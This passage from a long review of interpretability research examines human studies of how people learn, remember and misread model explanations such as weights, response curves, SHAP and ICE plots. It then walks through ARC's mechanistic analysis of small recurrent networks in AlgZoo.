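Measuring that help would have required a group that got feedback but never saw an explanation, and all three groups saw one. The tree group is a partial substitute because it got the same kind of feedback. It did worse than the weights group on wine when the display was hidden (63.9% against 72.3%), so feedback alone probably doesn't explain the weights group's score. But people who had seen a tree may have tried to recall it instead of learning from the answers.

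The instructions also differed. The tutorial on weights suggested focusing on inputs that usually contribute a lot and checking whether their bars are very high or very low, a shortcut close to feature attribution. The tree tutorial gave no such tip, and told people they didn't need to copy the tree down because they would see it again. The weights group may have done better partly because it had better advice on what to look for.

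Two other features of the experiment limit what it shows about memory. The session took 51 minutes on average for 80 trials, so people usually had to remember the display for a few minutes at most. The researchers also excluded another 300 people, nearly as many as they kept, for failing a comprehension test that included questions about how to read the weights or the tree. The results therefore describe people who understood the display, and may overstate how well others would do.

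### A group that never saw an explanation

A related study by the same three researchers, *CoAX* (Rawshan, Wang and Lim, 2026), included the missing comparison. It tested 335 people on three datasets with five inputs each, after excluding 165 who failed the screening. Some participants saw no explanation. Others saw bars showing how strongly each input pushed the output towards either class, and another group saw a simpler version without the bars that pointed against the output.

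Each of two sessions began with ten training trials with feedback. Participants then did 36 test trials without feedback, half of them with the explanation hidden for those who had one. They couldn't keep learning from answers during the test, as people in the weights-or-tree experiment could. This table shows their accuracy:

| Data | Bars visible | Bars hidden | Never saw an explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
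| Income | 85.8% | 79.7% | 68.4% |
| Wine quality | 83.8% | 66.7% | 61.3% |
| Forest type | 94.7% | 56.6% | 58.0% |

On income and wine, but not on forest type, people who had trained with the bars did better when tested without them than the group that never saw explanations. Rawshan and colleagues report that, as a general trend, people who had trained with explanations did significantly better, but none of these three differences is significant in their tables of pairwise tests. The only significant difference is for people who had trained with the simpler bars on wine, who scored 69.1%.

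The researchers assigned only about one participant in seven to the never-explained group, or roughly 16 people per dataset, so even the 11-point gap on income could be due to chance. The study therefore leaves open how much explanations add to what people learn from examples, but it does show that people can do better than chance from examples alone. In interviews with 20 other people, those without an explanation picked out a few inputs that seemed to matter and ignored the rest.

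The large drops when the bars disappeared are weaker evidence about memory than they seem, because the bars changed with every case and adding them up nearly gave the answer. People had no fixed set of numbers to memorise, so they had to work out what the bars would have looked like for a new case. When the researchers fitted another simulation to the answers, only 32% to 65% of sessions with hidden bars matched a strategy of adding up remembered pushes. The rest matched one of tracking a few inputs, which people without explanations also used.

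### Typing the weights from memory

A more direct way to test memory is to ask people for the weights. Bo, Hao and Lim (2024), in *Incremental XAI*, did this with linear models that approximated a more complex model of house prices. They wanted to make weights easier to remember, and compared four displays with four inputs and a constant:

| Display | What people had to learn |
|---|---|
| Global | one set of weights for all houses |
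| Subglobal | separate sets for houses below and above 2,500 square feet |
| Incremental | one set for smaller houses, plus changes for larger ones |
| Local | a new set for every house |

In the incremental display, for example, floor area adds $95,000 per thousand square feet for smaller houses, and another $120,000 for larger ones. Training penalises every nonzero change in weight between the two. This keeps some weights the same for both kinds of house, so people have fewer numbers to learn than with two separate sets.

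The 160 participants had passed a screening test that 336 others failed. On each of 30 trials, they guessed the linear model's total and the complex model's price with the weights hidden. They then saw the weights and the total, guessed the complex model's price again and learned the answer. At the end, they typed the weights from memory.

The researchers expected people to recall the single global set best, because it has the fewest numbers. For most weights, they found no significant difference between the displays. But people recalled the constant much better with the incremental display than with the global or local ones, with an average error $456,000 smaller. People answered faster with incremental weights than with two separate sets, but did not recall them significantly better.

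With the weights hidden, people in the global group were off by $270,100 on average when they guessed the complex model's price. Their error fell to $145,100 once the display appeared. The display also showed them the linear model's total, which was often close to the answer, so the drop doesn't measure how much they had forgotten.

The guesses they made of the linear model's total before seeing it are a better measure. People with subglobal or incremental weights were off by $134,200 on average, and people with global or local weights by $231,600. The average house cost about $590,000, so these are large errors for people who saw the weights on every trial. But the averages include the first few trials, when people had had little chance to learn.

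The errors also suggest that people weren't calculating from the weights they remembered. A mistake in the constant would change the total by the same amount, unless mistakes in the other weights offset it. But between displays, people's errors in recalling the constant differed by $456,000, while their errors in guessing the total differed by only about $97,000. Bo and colleagues showed everyone the correct total after each guess, so people could have learned typical totals for small and large houses and relied on those instead of the formula.

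## Reading and redrawing response curves

People can type a remembered weight as a single number, but not a response curve. In *COGAM*, Abdul, von der Weth and colleagues (2020) instead asked people to draw a house-price model's curves from memory. They then treated each person's drawings as a model and compared its outputs with those of the displayed model.

### Bars, curves or a mix

The models predicted house prices in Boston from up to 12 inputs. One group of participants saw a linear model as a bar chart, where each bar's length showed an input's weight. Another saw an additive model as a grid of response curves. The third saw a mix, with curves for some inputs and bars for others. The linear model was the least accurate of the three.

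A program builds the mix by simplifying the additive model step by step. It drops the inputs that help least in predicting the price, replaces the straightest curves with bars and smooths the rest by penalising curvature. This produces many candidates, and the researchers chose one that was about as accurate as the full set of curves and, by their estimate, about as easy to read as the bars. They therefore tested the idea under favourable conditions.

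Of the 1,858 people from Mechanical Turk who tried the survey, 398 passed a test of reading line and bar charts. (The group sizes in the paper add up to 381.) Those who passed studied the display for as long as they liked, knowing that it would disappear. Then they recalled up to four of the inputs by drawing each curve on an empty chart or setting each bar to the weight they remembered. In a recognition task, they then matched the names of inputs to unlabelled charts. Finally, the display came back, and they answered questions about how much the price would change if one input went from one value to another.

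### From a drawing to a score

A drawn curve and a bar set to some length are hard to mark on the same scale. Abdul and colleagues solve this by marking the predictions that follow from them. They fit a smooth curve through each drawing, so that it has a height at every value of the input, and multiply each input shown as a bar by the weight the person recalled. Added together, these parts form a small additive model, which the researchers run on houses that they kept out of training. They run the displayed model on the same houses, counting only the inputs that the person had to recall. The results are called partial predictions because they leave out the other inputs. The score, "recall reconstruction", is the R² between the two sets of partial predictions:

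$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum (m-u)^2}{\sum (m-\bar{m})^2}$$

Here $m$ is the displayed model's partial prediction for a house, $u$ is the partial prediction from the person's drawings, and $\bar{m}$ is the average of $m$. A person who remembers the curves perfectly scores 1. Drawings that predict $\bar{m}$ for every house score 0, and worse drawings score below 0.

Suppose a display shows the hump from the earlier worked example, $3a(2-a)$, as a curve and the weight of -2 on *b* as a bar. A reader remembers that the curve peaks in the middle but draws it slightly too low, and recalls the weight as -1. With five held-out cases, the calculation goes like this:

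| *a* | *b* | Displayed model | Drawn height at *a* | Recalled weight × *b* | Reader's model | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | -2.00 | 0 | -1.0 | -1.0 | 1.0000 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.25 | 2.0 | -0.5 | 1.5 | 0.0625 |
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 2.5 | -1.0 | 1.5 | 0.2500 |
| 1.5 | 0 | 2.25 | 2.0 | 0 | 2.0 | 0.0625 |
| 2 | 0.5 | -1.00 | 0 | -0.5 | -0.5 | 0.2500 |

The squared errors add up to 1.625. The displayed model's outputs average 0.3, and their squared distances from that average add up to 12.175. The score is therefore 1 - 1.625/12.175, or 0.87.

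That is a high score for someone who halved one of the two effects. The reader also drew the hump too low, which partly made up for the wrong weight. With a perfect hump and the same halved weight, the score would have been lower, at 0.79. Recall reconstruction measures how well the remembered model would predict as a whole, so it can't show which part a person has forgotten. The score also depends on the held-out cases, because a badly drawn stretch of the curve lowers it only slightly if few of those houses have values there.

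Unlike the correlations in the lens model, the score also falls when a reader makes a constant error. A reader who gets the weight and the shape of the hump exactly right but draws the hump one unit too high would score 0.59.

In lens-model terms, recall reconstruction measures something closer to knowledge than to achievement, because a computer adds up the remembered curves and bars. Someone who scores 0.87 would probably do worse if they had to make the predictions themselves.

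### Bars are easier to remember, curves are easier to use

People took significantly longer to study the full set of curves than the bars or the mix, and their recall scores were significantly lower with the curves. The bars and the mix did not differ significantly on either measure. One participant who had seen only curves said that some "didn't seem much different from random noise". Recognition was much easier than recall. People matched 3.16 of four inputs correctly on average, with no significant difference between the displays.

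The what-if questions produced the opposite ranking. People with curves gave the most accurate answers, followed by people with the mix and then people with bars. A reader can answer from a curve by finding two heights and subtracting one from the other, but a bar requires multiplying the weight by the change in the input. One participant complained of having to do "a large portion of the math". Negative weights caused further confusion.

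The two rankings are compatible because the tasks call on different abilities. People answered the what-if questions with the display in view, so they could simulate the model step by step. Recall tests what they could still base their intuition on without the display. A designer would choose bars from the recall results alone but curves from the what-if answers alone. The study didn't include what-if questions with the display hidden, which would have shown whether people can use the curves they remember.

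The recall scores also measure memory of different things, since a bar is one number while a curve can rise, level off and fall. Someone who recalls a curve roughly may know more about how the input affects prices than someone who recalls a bar exactly, yet score lower. Abdul and colleagues define another measure, which compares the person's model with the actual house prices. It could give credit for this extra knowledge, but it would also give credit for what the person already knew about houses.

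The paper is inconsistent about which display people found easiest to understand. According to its statistical test, people found the bars and the mix easier than the curves, but its summary says the bars were the hardest.

### Counting the bends

Abdul and colleagues count "visual chunks" to estimate how hard a display is to read without having to test it on people. Reversals of trend divide a curve into chunks, so a curve has one more chunk than it has peaks and troughs. The hump has two, one rising and one falling. The idea comes from psychological research in which people took longer to understand graph lines that changed direction more often. NUS Computing's *Human-centred explainable AI* (2020), an article from the researchers' university, compares chunks to the groups of digits that people use to remember a phone number.

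Straight lines and bars might take more or less effort than a chunk of a curve, so the researchers ran a calibration study with 305 people, out of 1,318 who tried. Each person memorised one of 27 displays, which had 4, 8 or 12 inputs, different shares of curves, and either straight lines or bars for the remaining inputs. The researchers then fitted a formula to the logarithm of the time people spent reading:

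$$\log t = 0.385\,n_{\text{curves}} - 0.073\,n_{\text{chunks}} + 0.071\,n_{\text{lines}} + 0.049\,n_{\text{bars}} + \dots$$

The remaining terms are a constant and adjustments for the person's age and recall accuracy. The formula explains 34% of the variance in log reading time, so most of the variation comes from other factors, such as how thorough people were.

Curves in this study averaged about 3.4 chunks, so a typical curve adds 0.385 - 3.4 × 0.073, or about 0.14, to the logarithm of reading time. A straight line adds 0.07 and a bar adds 0.05. If the logarithm is natural, which the paper doesn't specify, reading time increases by about 15%, 7% and 5% respectively. One curve therefore takes about as long to read as three bars, which somewhat supports the researchers' idea that a single curve can be a better use of a reader's effort than several weights.

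The formula gives much less support to counting chunks. The coefficient for chunks is negative, so for a given number of curves, people spent less time when the curves had more bends. The researchers suggest that people take in several chunks at once. But they also say the number of chunks per curve was mostly fixed, so the study could hardly separate the effect of more bends from that of more curves.

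The researchers then combine the two terms into a cost of 0.039 per chunk and express the other costs relative to it. They give a bar a weight of 0.686, but this appears to be its cost relative to a straight line. Relative to a chunk, it should be about 1.2. The mistake matters because they used the calibrated weights to choose the mixed model for the main study.

### How much effort a curve seems to take

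Kruschel, Bohlen and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Visual Properties of GAM Shape Plots*, asked people directly how much mental effort a curve takes. They generated 1,120 response curves by fitting three types of additive model to 20 real datasets, and selected 144 that varied widely in shape. They removed the input names and put all the curves on standard axes, so that only shape could affect people's answers. Of the 83 people they recruited, 57 correctly answered all five questions on a test of reading line graphs. These 57 practised reading values from curves, then ranked some curves by effort, compared others in pairs and rated 32 on a scale from 1 to 9.

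The researchers tried to predict the average rating of each curve from its length, its number of peaks and troughs, and three other properties. The number of peaks and troughs, $k$, worked best:

$$\text{effort} = 1.724 + 1.377\,\ln(1+k)$$

This formula explains 86.4% of the variance in the average ratings. Without the logarithm, it explains 73.2%, because each extra bend adds less effort than the one before. Going from one bend to two raises the predicted effort by 0.56 points, while going from eleven to twelve raises it by 0.11. The predicted effort is 2.7 for the hump, which has one peak, and 7.1 for one jagged curve with 50 peaks and troughs.

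Kruschel and colleagues argue that their measure improves on visual chunks, but the number of chunks explains 85.7% of the variance when it is also put on a logarithmic scale. Under Abdul's definition, the number of chunks is $k+1$, so the two measures would be equivalent. The small gap between them presumably arises because the two programs count different wiggles as reversals.

The 86.4% is also based on averages over at least 12 people per curve, and averaging removes most of the disagreement between individuals. When a person had to pick the more demanding of two curves, the formula matched their choice 75.4% of the time, contradicted it 15.6% of the time and otherwise gave a tie. Even the average ratings matched individual choices only 80.3% of the time, so the formula had little room to do better.

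Effort ratings are a different kind of evidence from correct predictions. Kruschel and colleagues mention a preliminary analysis in which more people misread values from curves with a higher predicted effort, so effort and accuracy are probably related for single curves. But in Abdul's study, ratings of mental effort averaged 5.77 out of 7 and did not differ significantly between the displays, although reading times, recall and what-if answers all did. Abdul's participants each saw only one display and had nothing to compare it with, whereas Kruschel's saw dozens of curves.

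Even when the ratings are reliable, they can be a poor guide to how well people would predict from memory. For example, a curve might climb steadily but have 50 tiny peaks and troughs. The formula gives a predicted effort of 7.1, but a reader who remembers only "it goes up" could predict the curve's height almost perfectly. The hump looks easy, but people learning from examples tend to try a rising line first, and someone who remembers the hump that way will be badly wrong at high values of *a*.

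### Data scientists who trusted the spike

People with machine learning experience can still misread response curves. Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020), in *Interpreting Interpretability*, watched 11 data scientists at a large technology company explore a model that predicted whether people earned more than $50,000 a year. Six had an additive model with response curves, and five had a more complex model with plots from SHAP, a method that divides each prediction into contributions from the inputs.

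The researchers had planted errors in the data. For example, they changed the age of 10% of the high earners to 38, the average, to imitate a common way of filling in missing values. This produced a sharp spike at 38 in the age plot. Only four of the 11 participants questioned the spike or said it needed checking. One participant with the additive model wasn't sure why 38 would have the most positive influence, but concluded that "the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense". On average, participants noticed 2.5 of six problems, but rated their confidence in their understanding of the plots at 5.6 out of 7.

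People who took the spike at face value could still have done well in forward simulation if they remembered it, because the model did give 38-year-olds a higher score. They were mistaken about the data and the world, as were the people who accepted the inflated prices of flats with too many bathrooms.

In a follow-up survey, Kaur and colleagues asked 197 people with machine-learning experience what the axes of the plots represented. For the score axis of the response curves and the corresponding SHAP plots, 1.9% gave an accurate description and 7.5% a partly accurate one. Another 43% just repeated the axis title, and 47.6% showed no understanding. Many thought the scores were the model's predictions or the true labels.

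How much this confusion matters depends on the question. In the hump version of the worked example, *a* contributes 1.08 when it is 1.8, but the total score for (1.8, 0.8, 2) is -0.52, so a reader who mistakes the height of the curve for the output would get the class wrong. The same reader could answer a what-if question correctly by accident, because moving *a* from 1 to 1.8 lowers both its contribution and the total score by 1.92. Reading the change off the curve fails in a model that converts the score into a probability, as the income model did, because the change in probability also depends on the other inputs.

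People who saw the additive model's plots answered multiple-choice questions about what the plots showed more accurately than people who saw SHAP plots, and reported less effort. But neither group was cautious about the model, and about two thirds of all participants leaned towards calling it ready for use. Some people saw charts of the inputs' importance with the names swapped, so that the least important inputs appeared to matter most. They reported less confidence that the model was reasonable, but rated it no less ready for use. Participants with more machine-learning experience read the plots more accurately and were less willing to use the model.

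### What one curve leaves out

When inputs interact, meaning that the effect of one depends on the value of another, a single response curve can only show an average.

*Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* (2026) has a simple example. The output is

$$y = x_1^2 + \log|x_2| \, \sin\!\left(\tfrac{\pi}{2}x_3\right)$$

and all three inputs vary between -1 and 1. When $x_2$ is 0.1, its logarithm is about -2.3. The second term is then -2.3 if $x_3$ is 1 and +2.3 if $x_3$ is -1. Averaged over $x_3$, these effects cancel out, so an additive model fitted to the data gives $x_2$ a nearly flat curve. A reader would conclude that $x_2$ hardly matters, although it can move the output by several units. The additive model explains 53% of the variance in $y$, compared with 97% for a model that also has terms for pairs of inputs.

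The study's main example is a model of hourly bike rentals. On working days, moving from 8 am to 10 am lowers the predicted number of rentals by 353, because the morning commute is over. On days off, the same move raises it by 134. The average change over a seven-day week would be a fall of about 214, which is wrong for both kinds of day.

The average can mislead someone who wants to predict the model, depending on where the curve comes from. An additive model predicts the same change on every day, so a reader who learns its curve will simulate it correctly and share its errors about rentals. But people also use such curves to summarise more complex models. The reader will then mispredict the model, and can't tell this from the shape of the curve.

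One remedy is to add a heatmap for each pair of interacting inputs, with colour showing their joint contribution. The 2026 study instead proposes drawing several curves for the same input, such as one for working days and one for days off. This needs only ordinary line charts, but the number of curves can double with each further condition. Some effects also stay hidden. In the bike model, the effect of temperature changes between 6 am and 7 am, so moving the hour past that point changes the prediction by an extra 36 to 334 rentals that the curves for the hour don't show. A dotted line marks the jump but can't show its exact size.

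The researchers tested the two displays on 25 people, from novices to experts, with multiple-choice questions about how changes in the hour affect predicted rentals. People answered 54% of the questions correctly with the curves and 34% with the heatmaps. The gap was larger on a form of inverse task, in which they had to find how much time must pass for the change in hour to lower the prediction by 50 rentals. There, 40% were right with the curves and 12% with the heatmaps, compared with 68% and 56% on the other question.

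This study is a rare but weak test of predictions made from response curves. Everyone used the curves first, after a warm-up with five questions about curves and none about heatmaps. The scores appear to rest on only two questions per display. The curves' advantage over the heatmaps came almost entirely from the 13 people who rated themselves advanced or expert, who scored 65% with the curves and 31% with the heatmaps. Judging by the published percentages, the other 12 gave ten correct answers out of 24 with the curves and nine with the heatmaps, so the study provides almost no evidence that the curves help beginners.

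Interactions seem to be hard to display in any format. In a test of *FINCH* (2025), a tool for visualising interactions in complex models, participants found the display of interaction effects the most difficult part, even though they all had a lot of experience with machine learning.

### One person's curve

An individual conditional expectation (ICE) curve also avoids averaging. It shows how the model's output for one person would change if one input changed and that person's other inputs stayed the same. It is exact for that person but may be wrong for everyone else.

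In *Explanation Navigator*, Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026) tested how well people recognise this limit. Their model was a small neural network that scored applications for a higher credit-card limit from six inputs. In interviews, all nine participants assumed that the trends in one applicant's curves would hold for other applicants. All nine also used the steepness or shape of an input's curve to judge how important that input was to the applicant's current score. But an ICE curve shows how the score would change if the input changed, not how much the input's current value contributed to the score.

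In an online experiment with 316 people, half saw ICE curves and the rest saw a chart of how much each input had contributed to an applicant's score. Everyone answered ten questions about two new applicants while looking at the display for each, and could choose "cannot tell from this explanation" for any question. The ICE curves showed the answers to four questions, which asked whether the score would rise or fall if an input increased, and which input the applicant could change to reach a score of 50. For people who saw these curves, "cannot tell" was the correct answer to the other six.

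The 54 people who saw only the curves and a short description answered 40.1% of the questions correctly overall, but only 16.4% of those whose correct answer was "cannot tell". This implies they got about 76% right on the questions the curves could answer. Most of their errors therefore came from reading too much into the curves rather than misreading them. A test with only answerable questions would not have shown this.

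Applying one person's curve to others is a mistake with this network, but it would be correct with an additive model. In an additive model, everyone's curve has the same shape on the score scale, because the other inputs only shift the whole curve up or down. A reader who learned this rule from additive models would be wrong to apply it to the network, and a single curve doesn't show which kind of model produced it.

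Xuan and colleagues also tested a chatbot. People could ask it about two practice applicants, but couldn't use it during the test. For some people, it explained why certain questions couldn't be answered from the ICE curves, and their accuracy on the "cannot tell" questions rose to 34.3%. For others, it also showed a different chart that contained the answer, and accuracy rose to 60.6%. The explanations alone may have made people slightly too cautious. Their implied accuracy on answerable questions was about 72%, four points lower than without the chatbot, though a difference that small could be chance. People who also saw the other charts got about 89% of the answerable questions right.

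## Reading recurrent networks of 10, 32 and 432 parameters

Most people in the studies described so far had no special training and only minutes to look at a model. *AlgZoo* shows how far experts get with much more time. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that works on ways to check how AI systems will behave, published this collection of neural networks in January 2026. The networks have 8 to 1,408 parameters and are trained on simple tasks with known answers. ARC's researchers believe they more or less fully understand a network with 32 parameters, but they failed to understand one with 432 despite substantial effort.

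ARC released the networks during a debate about how much of a neural network people should try to understand. A Google DeepMind team had announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels et al., 2025) that it was moving away from ambitious reverse-engineering and towards solving practical problems directly. ARC answers that anyone who still hopes to fully understand a large language model should first be able to do the same easily for a network with a few hundred parameters.

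### Running a network and understanding it

A recurrent network takes in a sequence one number at a time and keeps a hidden state, which is one value for each hidden neuron. At each step, it uses the same weights to compute a new hidden state from the old one and the next number. Each neuron adds up its weighted inputs and replaces a negative total with zero (an operation called ReLU), as the hidden nodes in the worksheet study did. After the last number, a final set of weights turns the hidden state into one output per position in the sequence.

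The networks in this section have to give the highest output to the position of the second-largest number, which is the smaller number when there are only two.

ARC built the simplest network by hand. It has two neurons, *u* and *v*, which start at zero. For each number *x*, their new values are

$$u' = \mathrm{ReLU}(x - u + v) \qquad v' = \mathrm{ReLU}(-x + u - v)$$

and the two outputs at the end are $u - v$ and $v - u$. That makes ten weights, all of them 1 or -1. For the input (3, 1), the calculation goes like this:

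| Step | *u* | *v* |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 |
| After 3 | ReLU(3) = 3 | ReLU(-3) = 0 |
| After 1 | ReLU(1 - 3 + 0) = 0 | ReLU(-1 + 3 - 0) = 2 |

The outputs are -2 and 2. The second is higher, so the network picks the second position, which is correct because 1 is smaller than 3.

A person can repeat this for as many pairs as they like, without a single mistake, and still not know whether the network is right about the next pair. One line of algebra settles it. For any number *x*,

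$$\mathrm{ReLU}(x) - \mathrm{ReLU}(-x) = x$$

because one of the two terms is always zero. After the first number $x_0$, the neurons hold ReLU($x_0$) and ReLU($-x_0$), so $u - v$ is just $x_0$. After the second number $x_1$, they therefore hold ReLU($x_1 - x_0$) and ReLU($x_0 - x_1$). By the same identity, the outputs are $x_1 - x_0$ and $x_0 - x_1$, and the second output minus the first is always

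$$2(x_0 - x_1)$$

This is positive exactly when the second number is smaller, so the network gives the correct answer for every pair of different numbers. For (3, 1) the difference is 4, as the table shows.

Someone who knows this can predict the outputs without looking at the weights. They can immediately give the outputs for (-4.5, 10), which are 14.5 and -14.5, and they know that raising $x_1$ by half a unit always lowers the difference between the outputs by 1. In the earlier studies, readers had to choose between a slow exact calculation and a fast rough impression. Here the prediction is both fast and exact, but only because the network does something as simple as subtraction.

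### Deriving an error rate of 1 in 13,000

Training produces a less tidy network of the same size. It gets about one in 13,000 pairs wrong when both numbers come from a standard normal distribution (a bell curve centred on zero). ARC derived this error rate from the weights.

ARC first rescaled the neurons so that the two weights on the input became 1 and -1. Rescaling a neuron, for example by doubling all its weights from elsewhere and halving all its weights to elsewhere, doesn't change the network's outputs. After rescaling, the other eight weights have the same signs as in the hand-built network, but different sizes. Each neuron's weight on its own old value is between -1 and 0, and its weight on the other neuron's old value is at least 1.

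Suppose the first number is positive. After the first step, *u* equals $x_0$ and *v* is zero. After the second, the neurons hold

$$u = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - p\,x_0) \qquad v = \mathrm{ReLU}(r\,x_0 - x_1)$$

where *p* is at most 1 and *r* is at least 1. If $x_1$ is below $p\,x_0$, only *v* is active, and the network correctly picks the second position. If $x_1$ is above $r\,x_0$, only *u* is active, and it correctly picks the first. Mistakes are possible only in between, when the two numbers are fairly close and both neurons are active. There, the second output minus the first has the form $a_0x_0 - a_1x_1$, which has the right sign for every pair only if $a_0$ and $a_1$ are equal. In the trained network, they are equal to within about one part in 2,048. The same reasoning works when the first number is negative.

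The network therefore switches its answer along the line $x_1 = (a_0/a_1)\,x_0$ when it should switch along $x_1 = x_0$. The angle between these lines is about 1/4,096 of a radian. Every pair between them gets the wrong answer, and there are two such wedges, one for positive and one for negative numbers. All directions from the origin are equally likely, so the error rate is the wedges' share of a full circle:

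$$\frac{2 \times 1/4096}{2\pi} \approx \frac{1}{13{,}000}$$

ARC reports that the derived error rate is very close to the one it measured by running the network. The derivation also shows which inputs the network can get wrong. It could be wrong about (1, 1.0002), but not about (1, 1.01).

### Two ways to score an explanation

The figure of 1 in 13,000 is a mechanistic estimate, meaning that the network's overall accuracy was deduced from its structure and weights instead of from sampled runs. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (Winer, 2026) explains that someone making a mechanistic estimate cannot assume that behaviour they haven't seen resembles behaviour they have. For example, if two neurons rise and fall together on 100 random inputs, they cannot assume that the neurons do so in general, even as a small step in a longer argument.

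A mechanistic estimate can reflect little understanding of the network. If a network has to choose between ten positions, someone can estimate its accuracy as 10% without looking at its weights, and this still counts as a mechanistic estimate. ARC therefore scores estimates in two ways.

One score is the squared error of the estimate for a given amount of computing, compared with what sampling would achieve. If a network's true accuracy is *a* and we run it on *N* random inputs, the average squared error of the measured accuracy is

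$$\frac{a(1-a)}{N}$$

For the network with 432 parameters, *a* is 0.953, so 1,000 runs typically estimate it to within about 0.7 percentage points. A mechanistic estimate competes with sampling if it gets that close with no more computing than 1,000 runs need. ARC's derivation for the small trained network easily meets this standard. It took only a handful of operations, whereas even 13,000 runs can't reliably distinguish the network's error rate of 1 in 13,000 from one twice as high, because they produce only one mistake on average.

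The other score, surprise accounting, goes back to an earlier ARC article, *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* (2024). It adds up the coincidences that an explanation relies on, measured in bits. A fact with a 50% chance of being true by luck costs one bit, and a fact with a chance of one in 2,048 costs 11 bits. Whatever remains surprising about the network's accuracy after the explanation is added to the bill. For the small trained network almost nothing remains, because the derived accuracy is nearly exact. The explanation itself costs this much:

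| What ARC checked | Bits |
|---|---|
| The signs of the ten weights, and whether each of the four weights between neurons is larger or smaller than 1 | 14 |
| Which of $a_0$ and $a_1$ is larger in each of the four regions where only one neuron is active | 4 |
| That $a_0$ and $a_1$ agree to one part in 2,048 in each of the two regions where both are active | 22 |
| Total | 40 |

ARC calls an understanding full when the total is no larger than the number of bits of optimization that went into selecting the weights. The idea is that training should account for all the coincidences. If an explanation needs more coincidences than training could have produced, it must describe some regularity in the network as a series of accidents.

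The researchers think 40 bits plausibly meets this standard, since training probably had to make the coefficients nearly equal. But they didn't measure the amount of optimization separately, so this is partly a judgment call. When only one neuron is active, the ratio of $a_0$ to $a_1$ is the size of one of the weights between neurons, which ARC had already compared with 1. The four bits in the second row seem to be counted twice, so the total should be 36. That wouldn't change the conclusion here, but in a longer explanation such counting choices could add up.

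### Larger networks

ARC describes its method for the smallest network as "brute force", because it checks every region separately. These are the three networks it discusses, with the number of operations for one run, counted in the same way as for the worksheets:

| Parameters | Neurons | Numbers in the sequence | Operations per run | Accuracy | Accuracy of a hand-built network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
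| 10 | 2 | 2 | 23 | 99.99% | 100% |
| 32 | 4 | 3 | 111 | 98.5% | 99.99% |
| 432 | 16 | 10 | about 5,200 | 95.3% | 99% |

Slack and colleagues suggested that people can run a model by hand if it takes at most about 100 operations. The 32-parameter network needs close to 100, and the 432-parameter network needs about fifty times the limit.

Brute force stops working even sooner than the operation counts suggest, because the number of regions grows exponentially with the length of the sequence, and the number of bits the explanation needs grows with it. If each of the 432 weights is stored in 32 bits, the weights take up 13,824 bits. An explanation that checks one fact in each of 14,000 regions, where each fact is equally likely to be true or false, needs 14,000 bits and would be no better than a list of the weights.

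For the network with 32 parameters, ARC reduced the number of checks by using approximate symmetries, which let one calculation replace several similar ones. The researchers produced two estimates of the network's accuracy, using different amounts of computing, and found that they could roughly match the efficiency of sampling. They think they understand this network more or less fully, but are less sure than they are about the smallest one. They also learned from the analysis how to build a better network by hand, which is a good sign that they had understood the network's method and not just described its weights.

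### Running maxima

With 432 parameters, ARC looked for neurons that do something recognisable. After rescaling, neurons 2 and 4 turned out to depend almost entirely on each other and the input:

$$n_2' \approx \mathrm{ReLU}(n_2 + n_4) \qquad n_4' \approx \mathrm{ReLU}(x - n_2 - n_4)$$

Neurons 2 and 4 together keep track of the largest number so far. Neuron 2 holds the maximum before the latest number arrived, and neuron 4 holds the amount by which the latest number exceeded that maximum, or zero if it didn't.

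Three more neurons build on these two. Neuron 7 holds the maximum so far minus the latest number. Neuron 6 does the same but leaves the second-latest number out of the maximum, and neuron 1 leaves out the third-latest. With exact weights of 1, 0 and -1, the sequence 2, 5, 1, 3 would produce these values:

| Number | Neuron 2 | Neuron 4 | Sum of 2 and 4 | Neuron 7 | Neuron 6 | Neuron 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
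| 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| 3 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 2 | 2 | 0 |

In the last row, neuron 1 leaves out the 5. The largest of the other numbers is 3, and subtracting the latest number, also 3, gives zero. This kind of "leave-one-out maximum" is useful for the task, because the maximum of a list without its largest number is the second-largest number. ARC built a network by hand that computes all ten leave-one-out maxima and is right 99% of the time. However, it needs 22 neurons, and the trained network has only 16.

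These findings explain the weights coming into five neurons, which are 85 of the 432 parameters, but they didn't give ARC an estimate of the network's accuracy. They don't cover the 160 weights that produce the outputs. Most of the other 11 neurons have many strong connections, and ARC couldn't match most of the trained network's neurons to neurons in the hand-built one.

The approximations also make it harder to estimate how often the network is wrong. If neuron 2's weight on its own old value were 0.98 instead of 1, the stored maximum would shrink by 2% at every step, or about 15% over eight steps, and a later number could exceed the stored value without being a new maximum. Estimating the error rate requires keeping track of such errors, which grow as the neurons get more complex. A reader who wants only a sense of what neuron 2 does can ignore them.

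ARC expects a good estimate would have to combine this kind of analysis with the brute-force-and-symmetry approach, mostly by algorithm instead of by hand.

### Why weights between neurons are hard to read

*Visualizing Weights* (Voss, Cammarata and colleagues, 2021) compares a network's weights to the instructions of a compiled computer program and names three obstacles to reading them. All three occur in the 432-parameter network.

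A weight of -1 between neurons 2 and 4 means nothing to a reader until someone works out that neuron 2 holds an earlier maximum, whereas a coefficient for bathrooms is easier to interpret because everyone knows what a bathroom is. Neurons also have no natural units, so ARC had to rescale them before the pattern of ones and minus ones appeared.

Many effects are also indirect. The first of ten numbers affects the outputs only after passing through the weights between neurons nine more times. Researchers sometimes multiply successive sets of weights to get the overall effect, but this ignores operations like ReLU. Voss and colleagues describe an image network in which some neurons excite certain later neurons in some contexts and inhibit them in others. These effects cancel in the product, so the neurons look unconnected. Averaged response curves hide interactions in the same way.

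Finally, there are too many weights. People usually look at the largest ones and don't know how much the many small ones matter.

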